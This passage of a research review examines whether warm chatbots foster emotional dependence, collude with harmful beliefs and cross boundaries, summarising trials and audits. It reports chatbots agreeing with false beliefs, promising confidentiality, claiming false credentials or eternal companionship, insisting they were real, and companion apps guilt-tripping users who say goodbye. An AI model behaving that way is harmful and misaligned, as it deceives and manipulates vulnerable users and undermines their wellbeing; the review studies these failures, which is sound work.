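*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the kind of voice nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

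In an earlier summary of the study, OpenAI wrote that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. That would have been surprising, since discussing a personal problem seems more likely to create a bond than asking for a recipe. The later version of the paper reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier result is not a sound basis for a design rule.

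The two trials differed in several ways that could explain why only one detected an effect.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | The chatbot's whole manner, from cold to very warm | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice |
| People with each version | About 400 | About 330, if the groups were equal |
| Amount of use | Nearly the same for everyone | About five minutes a day, or more if people wished |
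| How they measured the bond | Sadness at the end of each week, reliance, wish for future companionship | Questionnaires on emotional dependence and problematic use |

Probably the most important difference is that Kirk and colleagues deliberately created a chatbot colder than most products on the market, whereas a neutral voice can still deliver kind and attentive words. Sadness that a week's conversations have ended is also milder and more common than emotional dependence, so it may be easier to change in a month.

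The lack of a significant result suggests that making a spoken chatbot sound less lively won't do much to prevent dependence if nothing else changes, though it doesn't prove that voice has no effect.

### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also reported more dependence and problematic use.

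Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week of the trial. She is lonely, so she talks to ChatGPT for an hour each evening, and at the end of the month she is still lonely and would hate to lose the chatbot. The breakup caused both her heavy use and her poor scores. For someone else, heavy use could cause loneliness by replacing evenings with friends. The correlation would look much the same in either case, so OpenAI describes such links as not causal.

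Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions, with lonelier people using chatbots more and chatbot users being lonelier.

Correlating use with dependence is also somewhat circular, because heavy users have more opportunity to say yes when a questionnaire asks whether they have trouble cutting down. And heavier use isn't always associated with harm, since Kai's heavier users ended up less anxious. To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would have to vary it themselves, for instance by limiting a random half of users to ten minutes a day.

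The MIT and OpenAI trial offers stronger evidence about a different outcome because it compares randomly assigned conversation topics. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to open-ended conversations, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal topics.

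This happened with ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers had not instructed to give emotional support. Being available and reasonably helpful may be enough to make a chatbot someone's preferred confidant, even if it isn't especially affectionate. But Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would prefer, and these people may have gone on confiding in their friends as often as before. Some may also have had good reason to change their minds after finding the chatbot more useful than they expected.

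### Adolescents prefer the warmer style

Younger users might respond more strongly to warmth. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot tells the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the "transparent" one, it mentions that AI doesn't have feelings, explains that many students feel left out in such situations, and suggests calmly telling the group about the problem. Both chatbots are supportive and encourage the student to speak up.

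The adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for emotional closeness than the plainer one (3.62 vs. 2.83 out of 5). They also found it more human-like (4.03 vs. 3.30), more likeable and slightly more trustworthy (3.95 vs. 3.64). It scored higher for helpfulness too (4.29 vs. 3.88), but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference was still larger than the one for trust, so the study is weak evidence that the plainer style was just as helpful.

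Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious on their children's behalf, but 53.4% also preferred the relational chatbot, while 28.8% chose the transparent one. These percentages exclude the 27 adolescents and 16 parents who wanted neither.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style also had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents, who may be at greater risk of relying on it. The scores suggest a less worrying interpretation. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the group that preferred the relational style scored 51.3 for anxiety, about the same as other young people. The group that preferred the transparent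 style had only about 35 members and was unusually calm, at 44.9. The relational group's score for family relationships was somewhat below average, at 46.6.

Nobody in the study talked to either chatbot. Reading a stranger's conversation for a minute can show which style is more appealing, but not whether a 13-year-old would still want that chatbot a month later, let alone depend on it. The study cites other research in which people who used a relational chatbot for a week felt a stronger bond with it than people who used a less relational one felt with theirs.

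The two conversations also differed in many ways. The relational chatbot used the first person, claimed to care, said it was proud of the student and promised to be available any time, while the other spoke in generalities and denied having feelings. The student also spoke differently, calling the day "awful" in one version and saying it "wasn't good" in the other. A chatbot that named the student's feelings warmly but made no promises might have scored nearly as well for closeness.

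If anxious or isolated adolescents do prefer the relational style, they might use an emotionally distant chatbot less and so depend on it less. But they might also leave it for a companion app with fewer safeguards.

### Is it dependence at all?

Some of this research may describe ordinary enjoyment in alarming terms. Attachment theory describes bonds between people, who usually owe each other something. According to research summarised in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, chatbots may imitate some functions of close relationships without reciprocity, mutual obligation or sacrifice. A person can miss a chatbot without having a bond of that kind with it.

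The comparison with addiction also fits poorly. People with a severe addiction continue the behavior even when it damages their health or livelihood, and Kirk and colleagues found no such damage. They also point out that larger doses usually deepen an addiction, whereas the warmest version of their chatbot put people off. On this view, most participants had a pleasant habit and were a little sorry to lose it.

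Other researchers defend both comparisons. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents the case that attachment theory does fit companion apps, as long as one distinguishes secure attachment from dysfunctional attachment. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a 2026 article, argues that chatbots share important features with known behavioural addictions: constant availability, quick and personal responses, and little social risk.

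UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who considered themselves addicted. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one described chest pain when not using it. These posts show that serious distress occurs but not how often, because people who use a chatbot happily have no reason to join a discussion about quitting.

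The disagreement is partly about what counts as dependence. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, proposes judging it by the user's flexibility rather than the strength of the bond. A man who is fond of a chatbot but rings his sister when it is offline has a strong bond and little dependence. There is more reason for concern if he repeatedly can't settle for the night without that particular chatbot. The amount of use would not distinguish these cases because, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, similar hours can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role in managing distress.

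Existing questionnaires often miss such distinctions. Many adapt questions about addiction to smartphones or social media, which can confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a tool, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. A programmer who uses a chatbot to meet a deadline and a widower who talks to one every evening might both say they would be upset to lose access. Other questionnaires measure how strong an emotional bond is, but not whether it causes problems.

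There is no sound estimate of how many chatbot users are dependent. Dependence on a chatbot is not an official diagnosis, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, found that researchers describe it in several competing ways. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, another 2026 review, concludes that the evidence on companion apps does not establish emotional dependency as a clinical disorder. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a questionnaire to measure the problem but warns against treating the scores as a diagnosis or an estimate of prevalence. The 23.0% in the British trial should not be treated as either one, since it describes trends during a paid study in which everyone had to use a chatbot.

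### What about people in treatment?

None of these studies recruited patients who were using a chatbot as part of treatment, although a third of the adolescents in the American study had received a mental health diagnosis at some point. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of British adults and note that their results apply to general assistants that people use for support, not to AI built for therapy.

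Patients could be more susceptible to dependence. A severely depressed person may have few friends left to call, and so may rely more on an affectionate chatbot. Patients could also benefit more from a bond with the chatbot if it keeps them doing exercises they would otherwise abandon. Missing the chatbot between sessions might be a temporary stage of treatment, much as an anxious client may rely on a therapist at first and gradually learn to manage without as much help.

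The same score for separation distress could therefore mean different things in a patient and a healthy volunteer. A trial would need to follow patients after the programme ended and check whether those who used the warmer chatbot had recovered, had other people to turn to, and could manage a bad night without it.

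## Does warmth make a chatbot go along with harmful beliefs?

Training a language model to sound warmer can make it accept more of its users' mistaken beliefs. It doesn't always, and much depends on the training examples. In experiments, replies that agreed with people distorted their judgement, whether the replies sounded friendly or machine-like. A chatbot that disagrees when it should, which it can do kindly, is therefore probably safer than one that is merely distant.

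### How collusion keeps a problem going

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) gives the clearest example of collusion. People with OCD have distressing intrusive thoughts, called obsessions, and perform compulsions to relieve the distress. A man who drives over a bump may fear that he has hit a cyclist and go back to check the road. He may also ask his wife whether he hit anyone. Her reassurance calms him for a while, but then the doubt returns and he asks again. Clinicians call her help "accommodation", and it tends to make the disorder worse. In exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment, he faces the doubt without checking the road or asking for reassurance.

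People with OCD can now seek reassurance from a chatbot instead of a spouse. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examined 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, 31 of which described compulsions that involved AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing, or having the chatbot make decisions. One person had stopped asking friends for reassurance and started asking ChatGPT, and suspected that the friends had mistaken this for recovery. Another found that Google gave reassurance too, but that ChatGPT addressed the specifics of each worry, which made it hard to stop. Some people came across reassurance without looking for it, in the AI answers that appear in ordinary web searches.

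A search page isn't warm, so this kind of collusion doesn't require warmth. The posts came from a single forum and Barkhuff alone classified them, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But they do show that chatbots behave inconsistently. ChatGPT eventually refused to answer one person's repeated questions, while another person reported that it had encouraged their compulsions.

Two other kinds of collusion are helping someone avoid what they fear and adding detail to a delusion. The table gives invented examples of all three.

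| What the user asks | A neutral reply that colludes | A kind reply that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A man with OCD asks for the tenth time whether he hit a cyclist | "There is no evidence that you hit anyone." | "This doubt is tormenting you tonight. I think another answer would only feed it. Could you leave it alone for ten minutes?" |
| A woman who has had panic attacks on trains asks for a route that avoids them | "Take the 14 bus, then the 62. The journey takes 95 minutes." | "No wonder you dread the train after that. I can look up buses, but could you try one stop by train first?" |
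| A man who thinks his neighbours are signalling about him asks what their porch lights mean | "In Morse code, three short flashes represent the letter S." | "It must be frightening to feel watched at home. I don't see a message in the lights, though. Is there someone you trust who could come over?" |

The replies in the middle column can all be true, so a chatbot could give only accurate answers and still help maintain a disorder.

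This makes collusion broader than sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less grounded in evidence or less likely to correct the user. Warmth and empathy alone don't count. By this rule the Morse code reply is sycophantic, because it proceeds as if the lights carried a message. The reply about the cyclist still colludes with the man's OCD, but it isn't sycophantic, because it contradicts his fear and is probably true.

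### Five models retrained to sound warmer

The best-known evidence that warmth causes agreement comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, by training them further on the rewrites so that they would imitate the warmer style.

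The original and warm models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions got 7.43 percentage points more wrong on average. (The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

Ibrahim and colleagues also varied the user's messages. Some included a personal remark, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and some included a wrong answer that the user believed.

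| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Of the personal remarks, expressions of sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models the most, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is worrying for mental health support, where users are usually sad. In the paper's example, a user feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm model sympathises and agrees.

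However, agreeing with users explains only part of the increase in errors. In the analysis that produced the 12.1-point figure, warm models made 6.8 points more errors, over half of that gap, even when the user had expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. The warm models had become less accurate in general on these questions, as well as less willing to contradict people.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

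The most important check was to train three of the five models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on cold rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, the cold models should have become worse too. But they performed about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 lower.

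This result gives only limited support for emotional distance, because adding warmth did harm but making an ordinary model colder brought little benefit. Qwen-32b and GPT-4o were about as accurate after cold training as before it, and only Llama-70b improved. Cold replies were also more direct than warm ones, so directness may explain part of the difference between the two.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they instructed models to be warm, though the losses were smaller and less consistent. Kirk and colleagues used steering instead of retraining and also found that warmer settings made their model more sycophantic, so the problem isn't limited to one method.

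### The same kind of training without the warmth

Six months later, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth had been blamed for a side effect of retraining. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of text can make it worse at other things, even if nobody intends to change its personality. To test this, they fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, training one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

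The models trained on replies with no change of tone also got worse. Llama's score on common misconceptions, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 whether the replies it learned from were warm or unchanged. Both teams used quizzes on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. Averaging the published scores on these three quizzes over the three models gives a loss of about 6 points after either kind of training, so warmth added nothing to the average loss in this experiment.

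Cold training left models intact and neutral training damaged them, but these two controls come from experiments that differed in several ways, so the results may not contradict each other.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three, all with about 8 billion parameters |
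| Control | Cold rewrites, for the three largest models | Original replies, for all three models |
| Test of agreement | The user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question | The user states an opinion on philosophy, language research or politics |

Shi and colleagues exposed their models to about five times as much training text, mostly with larger adjustments at each step, so the models had more opportunity to drift. Their models were also small. In the earlier study, Llama-8b was the only model that lost general knowledge after warm training, and it was not included in the cold control. Heavy retraining of any kind may harm small models, while larger ones may tolerate light retraining unless the new style itself causes problems.

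The quality of the original replies may also matter. They date from 2023 or earlier, so the models trained on them without a change of tone were learning to imitate an older ChatGPT. The cold rewrites may have removed some of the padding and errors in those replies. Neither team trained warm, cold and unchanged versions of the same model, which would be the best way to separate these explanations.

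The second study is weaker on agreement itself. Before any retraining, its models chose the user's stated opinion at least 93% of the time, so warmth had little room to make them more sycophantic. The questions also had no correct answers, and echoing someone's politics is different from affirming a false claim, such as telling a sad person the Earth is flat.

Together, the two studies suggest that fine-tuning a model on warm replies is risky, and that warmth is only one of the reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues still have the better evidence that warm models accept more false beliefs, because they tested this directly and on larger models.

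### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, which they call "adaptive", replies were direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Uniform warmth now lowered scores on the three quizzes by only about half a point on average. Some of the medical examples came from the medical quiz's training questions, so training on them may have raised scores on that quiz. But the uniformly warm models did worse on a test of honesty. This test records a model's answer without pressure, then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by requesting an article that "proves" the Moon landing was a hoax.

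| Honesty score (higher is better) | Before training | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models became less honest with uniform warmth and did better with adaptive tone. This complicates the claim in the paper's title that empathy is not to blame. Sticking to an answer under pressure is also more like resisting collusion than answering a trivia question is.

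The test has only 125 items, though, so the difference between the two DeepSeek versions could easily be chance. In the larger set of conversations, the warm models scored higher for honesty than the models with no change of tone, so the effect of warmth depends on what else the model is learning. The adaptive examples may also have contained clearer corrections of mistaken users. If so, those models improved because they were trained on examples of disagreement, and the reduction in warmth was incidental.

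An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this interpretation. They gave two models a plain prompt that banned emotional language and supportive comments, and compared it with seven other prompts. In one of these, "accuracy first", they told the models to be warm where appropriate but never to let warmth lead them to agree with wrong claims. With this prompt, Llama's honesty score rose from 0.50 to 0.85 and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Their empathy ratings on counselling questions also rose slightly, from 3.47 to 3.78 and from 3.67 to 3.79 out of 5.

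The plain prompt, which is roughly what an advocate of distance might write, made the models less honest and less empathetic than a prompt that allowed warmth and demanded disagreement. GPT-4o-mini was less honest with the plain prompt than with any of the other seven. Even with the "accuracy first" instruction, Llama echoed users' opinions 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%.

### What agreement does to people

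These tests measure what models write, but agreement matters only if it changes what people think or do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with everyday quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the writer, 11 AI models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

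One of their experiments varied warmth and agreement separately. In it, 804 Americans imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes, then read a chatbot's reply. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describes how the team wrote the replies. They took a GPT-4o reply that sided with the person at fault and produced a version that said the person was wrong. They then rewrote both in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", without changing the content.

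People who read a reply that agreed with them rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or put things right. The reply's tone had no significant effect on either outcome, alone or in combination with agreement. A machine-like tone did not protect people from bad advice, and friendly criticism seems to have worked about as well as neutral criticism.

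This is the most direct evidence on whether distance helps, but the participants were not patients, and each read only a single reply about somebody else's quarrel. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small effect of tone. A warm chatbot might have more influence on a lonely person who has talked to it every night for months.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their actions. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, about 1 point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair the relationship. People still rated the agreeing chatbot better and said they were more likely to use it again.

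Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version for comparison, partly because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as approval. A chatbot designed to keep its distance by withholding its opinion can therefore still seem to approve of what a user says. If someone says he is going to stop speaking to his brother and the chatbot gives him a list of ways to do it, he may reasonably take the list as approval.

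### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied the effects of continued agreement from a chatbot. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many involving doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone.

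At the end, people who used the agreeing chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent just as much time with others, and their mood was no worse. The measure of satisfaction was exploratory, so that result needs confirmation.

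A possible explanation is that the agreeing chatbot raised people's expectations. They felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. A friend who asks awkward questions may seem less satisfying after several weeks with such a chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one, often because it "understood me best".

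These results show that users easily mistake agreement for understanding, even when a chatbot's designers separate the two. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by using a second step to remove validating language. That step may also have removed some sympathy, so the results don't perfectly isolate agreement.

The same paper also reports a study of 1,099 people in which a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a quarrel more than a conversation with a neutral one did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore reflect the benefit of criticism rather than the harm of agreement. The practical conclusion for designers is similar, since users gain something from a chatbot that can disagree with them.

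### Tests closer to clinical practice

Factual quizzes are only an indirect test of whether a chatbot will go along with a user's harmful beliefs. In a quiz, the user asks each question once, and the reply can be checked against an answer key. A frightened person may return for hours to a belief that matters a great deal to them, and the harmful reply might be a true statement, an offer of help or a question that invites more detail.

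Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a test that comes closer. A language model played users with signs of depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment. Each simulated user sought something risky from the chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief, reassurance that would support avoidance, or help with a dangerous plan. The test covered 810 conversations with nine chatbots, each up to ten exchanges long, and another model scored the chatbots' replies for clinical risk. Its scores agreed with those of 27 clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, although both correlations were only moderate (0.49 and 0.41).

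Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and became more concerning as the conversation went on. In the worst cases, ordinary supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem. Encouragement might help someone with depression get out of bed, for example, but push someone with mania further into a reckless plan.

OCD produced the lowest scores, and requests for reassurance were the least risky kind of request. This may be partly because one conversation is too short to show the harm. A calming answer looks harmless on its own, but it becomes part of a compulsion when the person asks for it again the next morning.

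The simulated users were designed to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often collusion happens in ordinary use. The chatbots tested are also no longer current. Newer versions in the test were generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok, so results for today's models could be quite different.

Weilnhammer and colleagues did not vary warmth, but one of their results is weak evidence that a chatbot can be friendly and still resist collusion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means none. It still had the lowest score, 1.9, when OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced the Anthropic models that had played the users and judged the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues name Anthropic as one of the companies aiming for a warm manner, but nobody measured how warm Claude was in these conversations.

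Real conversations could provide better evidence than simulations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses people's conversations with chatbots to study delusional spirals, in which false beliefs become more entrenched as the conversation continues. These users had something at stake, which a quiz can't imitate. But logs alone can't show that warmth caused a spiral. Researchers would also need to know how the same person would have fared with a less warm chatbot that accepted the same ideas, or with a friendly one that questioned them.

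A warm chatbot can also fail users without agreeing with them, by offering comfort instead of help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models on 230 requests for advice. Raters imagined deleting every purely comforting sentence from a reply, then judged whether a useful answer remained. If a user has lost their job and has two months of savings, a reply that only says "You're not alone" would have nothing left, but advice to claim unemployment benefit today would remain.

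More capable models usually passed this test, and a model's failure rate had little to do with how often it flattered the user. In one set of replies, 35.0% were sycophantic but only 7.5% replaced substance with comfort. The training method made a large difference. When a request combined distress with a practical obstacle, the open model OLMo-2 failed 52.3% of the time after learning to imitate example replies, and 13.8% after further training on pairs of better and worse replies. The fine-tuning experiments on warmth used only the first method, so they may overstate the problem in products trained with both.

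### Is distance or disagreement the active ingredient?

The evidence favours having chatbots disagree with harmful beliefs over making them colder. When researchers varied tone and agreement separately, only agreement changed people's judgement. Making models colder mostly left their accuracy unchanged. Models were also more honest when told to be accurate, with warmth allowed, than when told to avoid emotional language.

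Distance may still help indirectly. Developers who fine-tune a model on warm replies can unintentionally make it more likely to agree with users, and standard knowledge tests may not detect the change. A team that can't test for this would be safer keeping the model's default tone, while one that can should include training examples in which a warm reply contradicts the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using responses from skilled therapists, who regularly have to do this, but consider it unclear whether such training would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

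Removing warmth would do little for the man who fears he has hit a cyclist. He needs a chatbot that recognises when he is asking for reassurance for the tenth time and declines to give it, and he may accept that more easily if the chatbot also acknowledges his fear. No study has tested this on patients. Researchers could give people with OCD one of four chatbots, each either warm or neutral in tone and either answering or declining repeated requests for reassurance, and compare their symptoms some weeks later.

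## Does distance prevent boundary violations?

Distance prevents some boundary violations by definition, since a chatbot that never claims to have feelings can't tell a user it loves them. But most of the violations researchers have recorded don't require affection. A chatbot can promise secrecy, invent a qualification or overlook a suicide risk while keeping a neutral tone.

### Crossings, violations and the slippery slope

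*The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), by the psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard, gave therapists much of their vocabulary for this subject. Gutheil and Gabbard use "boundary crossing" as a neutral term and reserve "violation" for a crossing that harms the patient. Whether a crossing is a violation depends on the context. One analyst declined to attend a patient's wedding but later went to the funeral of the patient's first child, and the patient found both decisions helpful. Another therapist went too far by writing a stern letter to a patient's employer about the workload. A crossing is also less likely to do harm if the therapist and patient can talk about it.

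Gutheil and Gabbard describe a "slippery slope" towards sexual misconduct. Therapist and patient start using first names, then talk about personal matters. A pat on the shoulder becomes a hug, lunch becomes dinner, and eventually they have sex. In one case, a psychiatrist visited a hospital patient from two to six in the morning, blaming a busy schedule, and the relationship later became sexual.

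They did not claim that every crossing leads there. They warned that juries and licensing boards often treat minor crossings as proof of sexual misconduct, and cited a Massachusetts doctor who was eventually exonerated. *This Couldn't Happen to Me*, an article that defends boundary theory, acknowledges critics' complaints that the theory makes therapists rigid and preoccupied with legal risk.

The evidence for the slippery slope is also weaker than it looks, because clinicians largely inferred the pattern from past cases of sexual exploitation. Most abusers may have begun by using first names, but many therapists who never abuse anyone use them too. To measure the risk, researchers would have to follow therapists who make small boundary crossings and count how many go further.

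For a chatbot, asking after the user's sister by name is at most a boundary crossing. A crossing becomes a violation if it harms the user, for instance by persuading them that they need nobody else. A therapist who moves from crossings toward violations usually wants something from the patient, whereas a chatbot's earlier words influence its next reply. Once it has written "I'm always here", a more intimate sentence may fit better than a restrained one.

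### Love, licences and secrets

*Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci) summarises the most serious example of a chatbot in a romantic role, which Reuters reported. A 76-year-old man with cognitive decline died after conversations with a flirtatious chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real and had invited him to meet in person.

Ordinary assistants can also claim a special bond with users. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models in conversations with simulated users. Llama told one user in distress, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and Qwen told another, "I will be with you forever". A third user believed they were awakening a conscious AI. When they mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

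Chatbots that claim false credentials are easy to find. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a character on Character.AI that had taken part in 40.1 million conversations and claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. Small print at the bottom of the page told users to treat everything the character said as fiction.

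In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated a newly sober man who distrusted the health system and wanted a private sponsor. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash promised him secrecy, agreeing to check-ins that would be "nightly, strict, and confidential", and "just between you and me". A model can't guarantee confidentiality, because it doesn't control what the company does with the conversation. The promise also encouraged the man to avoid people who could have helped him.

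### The Brown study and "deceptive empathy"

Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University spent 18 months observing seven trained peer counsellors, who wrote instructions to make language models act as therapists and tested the instructions on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real counselling transcripts.

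The researchers listed 15 ethical risks. Two, grouped under "deceptive empathy", concern closeness. These are phrases such as "I understand" and self-disclosure that makes the chatbot seem like a companion. One model wrote, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." The researchers consider any such reference to itself deceptive because a model has no self to refer to.

That is a strict standard. People disagree about whether models have anything like a self, and many people use "I understand" as little more than a courtesy. The study also had no real clients who could have been misled or harmed. Under Gutheil and Gabbard's definition, "I understand" is a boundary crossing, but nobody has yet shown that it causes harm. Promising a lonely person permanent companionship is much harder to defend.

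The other 13 risks include lecturing the client, reinforcing harmful beliefs, cultural bias and failing to recognise the limits of the model's competence. Some of these risks involve responses that are too cold. One model told a lonely, depressed client that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and offered no crisis line, which a psychologist called abandonment. The peer counsellor who felt it was wrong for an AI to say "I'm sorry to hear that" also complained that replies about suicidal thoughts "felt cold and sometimes dismissive". A chatbot could avoid both faults by naming the client's distress without claiming to share it.

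Brown University announced in a 2025 press release, *New study*, that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The study itself identified kinds of violation but did not measure how often they occur, and the models it used, from GPT-3 to Claude 3, are now old.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when users try to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times with each of six apps, and two people classified the replies.

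Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or described physically holding the user back. The manipulation appeared after only four exchanges, so it seems to be part of how the apps normally behave rather than something that develops in long relationships.

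The sixth app, Flourish, the wellness app from the student trial described earlier, produced no manipulative replies. Its chatbot adjusts its tone to the user's mood, so an app can apparently be friendly and still let people leave. Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time, which may have given its makers less reason to keep people talking. A single app isn't enough to separate the effect of its purpose from that of its finances.

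To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's reply, and participants were free to leave after receiving it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care." | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |
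| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 63 | 1.6 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

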